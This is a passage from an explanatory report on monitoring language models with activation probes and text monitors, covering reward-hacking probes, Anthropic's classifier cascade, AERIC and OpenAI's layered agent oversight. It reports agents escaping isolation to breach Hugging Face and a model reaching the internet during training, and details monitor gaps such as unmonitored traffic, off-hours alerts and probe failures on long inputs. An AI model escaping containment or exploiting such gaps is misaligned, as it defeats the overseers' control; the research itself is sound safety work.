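Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether models decide to call a tool before the first token of reasoning. They gave models a request and a list of tools, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the model would call one. Their main tests used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, one of which, When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice examples. Just before the reasoning began, the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 at the end. The predictions just before the reasoning and at its end agreed more than 80% of the time.

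The model may decide first and then write a justification, or the probe may detect a mismatch between the request and the tools, with the decision following later. The second explanation is plausible because the prompt alone settles the question in many of these tasks. If a user asks for a song and the only tool changes the volume, a careful reader can tell that the model shouldn't call it. Comparing the probe with a text classifier that reads only the prompt would help to separate these explanations. Either way, an early prediction is useful to an operator, because the system can send a doubtful request for review before the model generates thousands of tokens.

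### Reward hacking in agents

Goodfire, which sells monitoring tools, tested its probes on Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. These models are much larger and more capable than those in the studies above. The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference in means between simple synthetic code examples, then looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image-translation system that hid information it would need later. These subjects have little to do with the training code, which is evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure rather than just a coding style.

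Goodfire claims that its probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. This is encouraging, but showing which monitor is better would also require counting the cases that only the text monitor catches, with both monitors set to the same false positive rate. Results also need to be judged against how common reward hacking is. If 90% of runs contain it, a monitor that flags every run is right 90% of the time. Goodfire also defines reward hacking broadly. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation, which an operator might not want to stop a run for.

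### A correlation mistaken for the concept

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may not be the property it is meant to detect. For example, Sadeghi and Becker wanted a probe to detect questions that a model could not answer, and they used 4,000 factual questions. Each model answered every question six times and was allowed to reply that it didn't know. The researchers labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct.

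Each of the three models had declined to answer 68 to 92% of the questions with this label. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the direction between the two groups therefore mainly separated questions the model would decline from questions it would get right. Such a direction could help predict refusals, but it would be the wrong signal for catching confident false statements. The probe did no better than the entropy of the first answer token at separating errors that changed between attempts from errors the model repeated. Entropy needs no training data, so it is a sensible baseline for any probe of uncertainty.

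Probes also commonly confuse a topic with the property they are meant to detect. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on legitimate security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts but 6.7% of short legitimate security questions. Another probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Developers can reduce this confusion by training on many harmless examples of the same topic, as Kramár and colleagues did, but they can only include examples for confusions they have thought of. It would have been hard to anticipate, for example, that Kaplan's power-seeking readings would rise after training on correct medical advice.

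### Artificial examples

Real examples of bad behaviour are often rare, so developers write or generate examples, or borrow them from other datasets. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested a method that takes little compute. They place a labelled conversation from an existing dataset inside a fixed template with a question about harmful content. The model reads the filled template but generates no reasoning for the training set.

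For the Llama and Qwen models, training on artificial data worked almost as well as training on the model's own runs. With maximum pooling, the AUROC fell by less than 0.03. For the two Gemma models, it fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and from 0.93 to 0.82. Mean pooling removed most of this loss, which suggests that the activations still held the information but maximum pooling didn't extract it. A developer needs some labelled runs from the model to know which case applies, so artificial data may reduce the need for real runs but does not remove it.

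### From short inputs to long ones

Kramár and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of how probes fail on long inputs, using Google's Gemini. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using attack prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They then created long prompts by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

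A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% and 88%. Averaging had diluted the signal, as in the example of the 30,000-token run. Taking the single highest score avoided the dilution but made false alarms more likely, because any one of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long prompt could trigger one.

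Kramár and colleagues' remedy combines the attention probe with a windowed maximum. Within each window of ten tokens, the probe takes a weighted average:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its learned weight. The probe then keeps the highest $\bar{v}_t$ in the prompt. In practice, it uses ten sets of weights and scores in parallel.

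| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, windowed maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
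| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as text monitor | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better on long attacks than the windowed maximum, which needed only short training examples. But it was 22 times as expensive, because the stored activations no longer fit in the chips' memory and the developers had to keep moving them in and out.

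At least the smallest of the text monitors also had trouble with length. The windowed probe scored 2.6% on the study's overall error measure, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The error measure gives a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack, which suits a service where nearly all users are harmless. But it understates the difference between the probe and Flash, which missed 26% and 14% of attacks respectively in conversations that turned harmful over several turns. All the monitors also missed some requests that users had deliberately disguised.

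The probe's design affected its error more than the random starting point of its training did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points. Choosing the run with the best validation results lowered the error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while replacing the linear probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found a design that did about as well as the windowed maximum.

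These tests covered only prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to a long chain of thought. Chrabąszcz and colleagues limited their training examples to 8,192 tokens, and their harmfulness predictions gained little after about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Their good results with the mean are therefore weak evidence about an agent that works for hundreds of thousands of tokens and misbehaves in a few hundred of them.

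### When the model doesn't write out its reasoning

A model can also reason without producing text. In latent reasoning, it feeds a vector from its final layer back in as the next input several times, then writes the answer. This takes fewer steps than a written chain of thought, but a text monitor can read only the answer.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared monitors on versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One version wrote out its reasoning, one answered directly and two reasoned in vectors. Of the vector versions, one was trained with CODI, which supervises the vectors indirectly, and the other with SIM-CoT, which trains each vector to match a written step. On GSM8K, the version with written reasoning solved 62% of problems, the vector versions about 56% and the direct-answer version 26%.

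A monitor had to detect whether the model relied on a hint. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. The researchers ran each question with and without this hint, and counted the model as relying on it if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. The suggested answer was always correct, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by spotting wrong answers.

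The most reliable monitor was a probe on the activations of the answer tokens. The main alternative was a language model that the researchers had trained on the same labels, which makes for a fairer comparison than the untrained judges in the harmfulness study. The table shows AUROCs for the probe and the best text monitor in each case, on datasets that neither had trained on. For the latent versions, some text monitors read a rough translation of the vectors into words.

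| How the model reasons | New maths: probe | New maths: text | New questions: probe | New questions: text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No reasoning | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Latent reasoning, CODI | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Latent reasoning, SIM-CoT | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

In maths, the probe worked nearly as well on latent reasoning as on written reasoning. On everyday questions about social situations, it did much worse, and for SIM-CoT it was close to guessing. Supervising each vector more closely did not make the model easier to monitor.

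Ferreira and colleagues attribute text monitors' good performance in maths to visible contradictions. When the written-reasoning model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it didn't. For everyday questions, the reasoning can support almost any answer, and a similar mismatch appeared in only 26% of cases. To test this explanation, they replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from another question, and the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

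The best probe reads the answer tokens, so it gives a score only after the reasoning is over. An operator could then hold back the answer or ask for another attempt, but could not correct the reasoning partway through. Probes on the latent vectors also detected hint reliance, though with lower scores on everyday questions. The evidence comes from a single model with 1 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to follow hints, so it is only a rough guide to much larger models that leave part of their reasoning unwritten.

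### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

Steering by subtracting the probe's direction $w$ may not reduce cheating, even if activations along $w$ predict it, because a probe can predict a behaviour from something that merely accompanies it. In the two-dimensional example, the probe relies on B because B is less noisy. If the later layers of the model use A to determine whether it cheats, changing B will have little effect.

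Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B with a series of directions that runs from a probe to the difference in means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a small $\lambda$, the direction gives less weight to noisy dimensions, as a good probe does. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the difference in means. The researchers compared all directions with side effects held equal, measuring side effects by how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences. Without this control, a direction could appear to steer better only because it disturbed the model more.

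The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. For steering, however, the best directions lay closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them had 27 to 56% more effect than the difference in means. Much of that advantage disappeared when reading and steering used the same kind of text.

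Steering with a weak probe may have no effect on behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked in three models for a direction associated with changing answers to agree with the user, then removed it from the activations. A direction with an AUROC of 0.63 was statistically significant, but removing it changed nothing. The same was true of one at 0.71. Removing one at 0.78 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a minimum score, but the results show that a statistically significant probe can be useless for steering.

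*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar failure when steering reasoning. A probe could predict whether an error in the chain of thought would carry through to the answer, but adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding a random one. Steering did not change the error rate on any of the three types of problem. An early summary of the data had seemed to show errors rising from 5% to 30% because it mixed types with very different error rates, about 0% for two and 94% for the third. Testing random directions and reporting each type separately exposed the mistake.

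Other directions do change behaviour. Esakkiraja and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict tool calls but the difference in means to steer them. At the highest strength, with reasoning on, steering reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they were encouraging or suppressing the call. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play music, but when it was steered, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

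The written reasoning often adapted to the change. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models compare Qwen3-4B's reasoning on When2Call before and after steering towards a tool call. The two judges agreed on 58 of the reversed decisions, and in 53 of those they found that the steered model had invented facts or user intentions to support the call. Steering with a poorly chosen direction could introduce errors that look like ordinary reasoning, so operators should check the accuracy of steered runs as well as the behaviour they meant to change.

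A probe can help decide when to steer, even if the steering uses a different direction. In their experiment with factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards saying that they didn't know. In Llama, this raised the share of questions the model declined by 44 percentage points among those it had been getting wrong inconsistently, but also by 7 points among those it had been getting right. When the researchers steered only on questions the probe flagged, the loss of correct answers fell to 2 points, while 65% of the benefit remained. The results were less consistent in the other models. In Gemma, the probe made little difference because steering on every question had reduced correct answers by less than 1 point.

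## Monitors that run alongside the model and stop or escalate

The simplest way to use a monitor is to leave the model as it is and interrupt it when the monitor's score gets too high. The monitor runs in parallel with the model and scores each token or reasoning step as it appears. When it flags something, the system can end the run, replace the answer with a refusal, or pass the case to a stronger monitor or a person. If it flags nothing, the model's output is unchanged. The drawbacks are false alarms, delay and the extra computation the monitor requires.

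### The parallel loop

A linear probe can score each token before the model produces the next one, because it only multiplies and adds numbers the model has already computed. *AERIC* (2026), which presents a monitor for harmful conversations, calls this "same-pass" monitoring, meaning that the monitor may use anything the model computes during ordinary generation but may not run the model again. A text monitor processes the new words with its own network, so it usually works on batches of tokens, finished steps or whole turns.

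The operator also decides whether the model has to wait. A blocking system holds back each piece of text or each action until the monitor clears it, while an asynchronous system lets the model continue during the review. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes an asynchronous text monitor. It reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as deleting data or sending sensitive information, and can stop the conversation. The review doesn't slow the agent down, but the agent may delete the data before the review is complete. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. It also warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

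Stopping a run works better against harmful output than against reasoning errors. If a model is writing dangerous instructions, stopping it keeps the rest from the user. Stopping it after a mistake halfway through a proof prevents a wrong answer but leaves the user without a proof. To get the proof, an operator needs one of the methods in later sections, which try to correct the reasoning.

### False alarms over a long run

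Gao's calculation for a task with ten or twenty readings becomes much more severe when a monitor can raise an alarm at every token. If the monitor wrongly flags a harmless token with probability $q$, and alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-q)^n \approx 1-e^{-qn}$$

Even a monitor that wrongly flags only one token in 100,000 has about a 39% chance of interrupting a harmless 50,000-token run.

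| False alarms per token | Run of 5,000 tokens | Run of 50,000 tokens | Run of 500,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for a run of 50,000 tokens, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 5 million tokens. Even if the monitor raised no alarms in a test, the test would have to cover about 15 million harmless tokens before the operator could be 95% confident that the true rate was that low.

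The chance of a false alarm in a real run will usually be lower than in the table, because neighbouring tokens get similar scores. But false alarms tend to concentrate in certain kinds of work. A monitor that confuses computer security with cyberattacks might interrupt a security engineer nearly every time, and restarting the task wouldn't help.

Averaging scores over several tokens, as the windowed maximum does, lets the operator use a lower threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the monitor checks each token separately, the threshold has to be 4.26 to flag only one harmless token in 100,000. Now suppose a harmful passage of 16 tokens scores 2 on average, with the same spread. Each token has only a 1.2% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the monitor has about a 17% chance of catching the passage.

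If the monitor instead averages 16 independent scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.25. The operator can then lower the threshold to 1.07 without causing more false alarms per reading, and the average for the harmful passage will almost always exceed it. The gain is smaller when neighbouring scores are correlated. If the correlation between each score and the next is 0.5, the monitor catches the passage about 71% of the time.

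Many systems use an exponential moving average, which needs to store only one number:

$$m_t = \lambda s_t + (1-\lambda)m_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the new score, $m_{t-1}$ is the previous average and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the average responds. *AERIC* sets $\lambda$ to 0.3. If the score jumps to a new level, the average moves 51% of the way there after two tokens, 83% after five and 97% after ten. A smaller $\lambda$ filters out more noise but delays the alarm.

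A second stage can remove many of the false alarms that remain. Suppose the first monitor still flags one harmless token in 100,000, but a stronger monitor checks each flag and dismisses 99% of the false ones. The chance of interrupting a harmless run of 50,000 tokens falls from 39% to about 0.5%. This assumes the second monitor is no more likely to make a mistake on tokens the first wrongly flagged. If both respond to the same misleading topic, the benefit is much smaller.

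The second stage also misses some harmful runs. If the first monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and the second confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Operators therefore usually set a low threshold on the first monitor so that it misses few harmful runs, and rely on the second to dismiss the many harmless runs that the first flags.

### Scoring answers in context

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a cascade in commercial use. Its Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". In the first version, from 2025, one text monitor read the user's prompt and another read Claude's answer without the prompt. Together they increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of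 production traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. They first replaced the two monitors with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers look harmless without the question. The classifier checks the prompt, then rescores the exchange as new batches of tokens arrive. It blocks all further output the first time it flags something.

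The exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 fine-tuned for the task. Testers found serious failures about half as often as with the older design, but it needed 50% more computation. The researchers then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of an updated exchange classifier. The smaller model read all traffic and passed on about 10% of it. This reduced computation by a factor of 5.4, though much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it was still a language model reading every exchange.

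### A probe as the first stage

Replacing the small classifier with a linear probe removes most of that computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

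In the main experiments, the probe took as input the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, concatenated into one vector. During training, the probe's raw scores were averaged over a sliding window of 16 tokens, and $\bar z_t$ below is this average at token $t$. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the sliding-window average.

The training labels were also a problem, because each one applied to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to discuss weapons, ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The probe would then learn to score it at about 0.5, which would raise the monitor's score before anything harmful had appeared.

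Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the penalty at each token:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\ell\left(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\right),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the logistic penalty described in the previous section. The weights $w_t$ sum to 1, and the constant $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

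Suppose three points in an exchange have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2. The third point gets a weight of about 0.995, and the other two get about 0.0025 each. If the exchange is harmful, the total penalty is 0.15, compared with 2.72 if all points counted equally, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with little penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the third point is a false alarm, and the penalty rises from 0.72 with equal weights to 2.12. This heavier penalty suits a system in which one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

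The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get harmful answers. They set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and worked best together. The probe that used all layers let about 1.4% of harmful attempts succeed, and probes that used fewer layers let more succeed. The full probe did better than the smaller text classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which would matter to chemists and biologists even if most users didn't notice.

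Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Because the monitors had learned from similar examples, this is good evidence that the activations provided a practical advantage. The researchers chose the best mix of scores on the same test data, so the reported gain may be slightly too large. However, an equal mix did almost as well, which suggests that the result didn't depend on choosing the mix precisely.

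### The cascade in use

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe monitors every exchange during generation and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for these is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The second stage still uses the probe's reading, so a weak reading from the text classifier can't cancel a very strong one from the probe, as it could if the classifier decided alone.

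Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a background trial, or "shadow deployment". The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. If the probe had blocked exchanges instead of escalating them, it would have refused about one in 18.

This table gives the researchers' comparison of the four designs. They counted a failure as serious if an attempt produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

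| Design | Computation relative to older design | Serious failures per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The widely quoted 40-fold saving is for the final system relative to the single exchange classifier, and newer classifiers and software account for some of it. Relative to the cascade of two text classifiers, the saving was about eightfold, which is closer to the probe's contribution. If the older design still added 23% to the cost of running Claude, the new one would add less than 1%.

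Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the researchers added the probe. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the flag rate is not the same as the false positive rate.

Even a rate of 0.05% can affect long tasks. If each exchange independently had that chance of a flag, a task with 100 exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one refusal. The risk should be much lower for most ordinary tasks, which have nothing to do with weapons, but it could be higher for a long biochemistry project.

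Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the final system. They found one serious failure, but no general method that obtained answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The trend across designs is encouraging, but the exact ranking is uncertain because the failure rates in the table rest on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures. If the final system had been as easy to defeat as the oldest, 198,000 independent attempts would have produced 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Skilled testers outside the main programme did find general methods against the earlier cascade of text classifiers, with considerable effort.

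The system addresses a narrow kind of harmful output, for which ending the answer is acceptable. It would not catch a faulty argument or an agent that has forgotten its goal unless the text was also about these weapons.

### Raising the alarm before the harmful text

If a monitor detects harmful text only once it is obvious, the user may already have read part of it. *AERIC* tries to predict harm shortly before it appears, in conversations where no single phrase is openly dangerous. For example, a reply to someone in distress might stay polite while gradually encouraging self-harm.

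Its score combines three linear readings of the activation:

$$g_t=f_t-\alpha c_t+\beta r_t$$

The first, $f_t$, estimates whether harmful text will begin within a fixed number of tokens. The second, $c_t$, detects signs that the answer is supportive, cautious or meant to calm the situation. Subtracting it reduces false alarms on answers that use emotional language but offer sensible help. The third, $r_t$, measures how the activation has moved away from the prompt's activation. Its training compares safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so it learns which movements tend to lead towards harm. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third readings. The moving average described above then smooths the result.

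The monitor first compresses each activation to 128 numbers. Each of its three readings then needs 128 weights and one constant, so training adjusts only 387 parameters. The stored monitor is larger, about 1.6 million numbers for Qwen3-8B, mainly because it includes the fixed table used for compression.

In a test with 63 harmful prompts, monitoring Qwen3-8B's internal state increased its average response time by 2.34%. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a text monitor which scores answers as they appear, increased it by 79.40%. Two other text monitors, designed to judge complete answers, increased it by 159% and 217% when the researchers ran them repeatedly on the growing text.

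AERIC had far less delay than the text monitor, Qwen3Guard, and performed about as well or slightly better. On DiaSafety, a set of 1,094 conversational examples, AERIC had an AUROC of 0.714 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.683 for Qwen3Guard. On 550 examples of harmful and harmless advice, AERIC scored 0.858 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.822. The 95% intervals overlap on both datasets, and Qwen3Guard did slightly better on another measure of ranking on DiaSafety.

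The researchers also let two models answer harmful requests and counted how often the alarm went off within the first 64 tokens. It went off for 64% of HarmBench requests with Qwen and 47% with Gemma, and for 68% and 74% of SocialHarmBench requests. Depending on the test, the alarm would have kept an average of 24 to 42 tokens from the user. Because a model may refuse a harmful request by itself, these percentages aren't the share of harmful answers that the monitor caught.

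The threshold for these tests allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe examples in a separate calibration set. If the same rate held in use, halting every flagged answer would make an assistant very frustrating to use. Such a monitor would be more practical as the first stage of a cascade, since Anthropic's probe also escalates about one exchange in 18. *AERIC* leaves open what a system should do after an alarm.

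### Checking each step of the reasoning

The two systems above look for harmful content. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) presents a text monitor for the reasoning itself, so it is the closest comparison for an internal-state monitor of drift. The monitor is an ordinary language model with detailed instructions and needs no further training.

The system divides the chain of thought into steps as the model writes. The monitor receives each new step with a record of the earlier ones and checks for nine types of error. Three are errors in interpreting the problem: misunderstanding the question, leaving out a condition, or translating the words into the wrong symbols. Three occur while solving it: invalid logic, wrong calculations and contradictions. The last three concern the overall course of the reasoning: looping, straying from the question, or reaching a conclusion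 without the steps needed to support it.

If a problem asks for the cheapest route that avoids motorways and the model finds the cheapest route overall, the monitor should flag the step where the model dropped the condition, even if every calculation is correct. It then sends a signal that halts generation. The monitor also identifies the type of error, so an operator could use its output to correct the reasoning, which they could not do with a single number from a probe.

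A reasoning model often tries an idea, finds that it fails and moves on. A monitor that flagged every failed idea would interrupt good work, so Wang and colleagues instructed their monitor to tolerate exploration.

The researchers first labelled 4,155 chains of reasoning, from ordinary problems and deliberately disrupted runs, and found all nine types of error. They then tested the monitor on 450 recorded chains, using four language models in turn. The best version identified the faulty step 87.11% of the time, more than 19% ahead of the best process reward model (a network trained to score individual steps of reasoning).

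Wang and colleagues report almost no false alarms on correct reasoning, but their test is too small to settle the question for long runs. Even if all 450 chains had been correct and none had caused an alarm, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.7% per chain, at 95% confidence. They also report negligible delay, which is plausible because the model keeps writing while the monitor reads. The system still needs extra compute, because a second language model has to process every step.

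The 87% figure contrasts with the earlier result of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, in which a language model did little better than guessing at predicting from the reasoning whether a mathematical answer would be right. The tasks differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues gave their monitor a list of specific errors and included chains with deliberate disruptions, which may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. Steering also requires more than finding the faulty step. Stopping there saves computation and prevents a wrong answer, but the problem remains unsolved until the model or a person tries again.

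### Layered monitoring of agents at OpenAI

Agents are harder to monitor because they can work for hours and take many actions that each look ordinary on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during that evaluation.

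On 29 October, OpenAI described an expanded system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* explains that the system's layers use little computation at first and more as suspicion grows.

| Layer | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's activations | Pass suspicious activity to the next layer |
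| Model reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Ask for an investigation |
| Investigating agent | The agent's full history, with tools for running code in isolation | Reconstruct what happened |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript together with network logs and other records | Decide whether to alert a person |
| People | The alert and its evidence | Investigate and intervene |

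OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means many false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. This sample lets the company estimate how much the probes miss.

Such a sample is better at finding repeated behaviour than single events. If the probes always miss a certain fault, each occurrence has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. The chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 51% after 14 independent occurrences and 90% after 45. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. At that rate, a fault would have to occur about 1,150 times to have a 90% chance of appearing in the sample.

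According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes don't screen reinforcement learning runs (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) of the most advanced models or internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both go straight to the model reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of this activity to save the reviewer any work.

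For these two kinds of activity, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free space in its context window. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second could produce 90,000 tokens in that time, whereas a probe can act at the next token. Goodfire promotes its reward-hacking probes for real-time detection.

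### The Hugging Face replay and the September case

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point.

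In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their isolation.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation of the replay. A replay of one known incident also can't show how often the system would miss a different kind of incident or raise a false alarm. The September case is stronger evidence because the monitors were working live. Both results concern detection and the speed of the human response. The system did not correct the agents' reasoning and return them to their task, and the remedy after the September alert was to stop a large amount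 of training.

The results also provide little evidence about the value of reading activations. If the routing that NDTV Profit describes was already in place in September, the alert in the training run came from a model reading text. In a personal blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that OpenAI's report on the July incident made a similar claim for its chain-of-thought monitor, which the company said would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Henry searched OpenAI's 51-page report and the 91-page report by METR, one of the outside investigators, and found no mention of activations in either. The incident is therefore good evidence for keeping a monitor running, but it doesn't show that an internal-state monitor would have done better than a text monitor.

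Incomplete coverage remains a practical concern. For models at least as capable as its flagship GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, tested an earlier version of the system between 21 July and 11 August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic the system should have covered might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they identified. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, presents monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside alignment training, isolated environments and systems that block harmful output.

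A fast alert also helps only if someone is available to act on it. Diario TI reports that, outside the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI's alerts reach people only during working hours, and that alerts are switched off for internal Codex traffic. An alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning, which is about twice the warning time in the Hugging Face replay.

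## Adjusting temperature and token probabilities

An operator can change the probabilities of the next token instead of stopping the run. The simplest controllers set the temperature according to the entropy of the model's own probabilities. Guided decoding uses a learned score to favour some tokens over others. Neither method changes the model's parameters or the text it has already written.

### Entropy as a signal

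If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, the entropy of the next token is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

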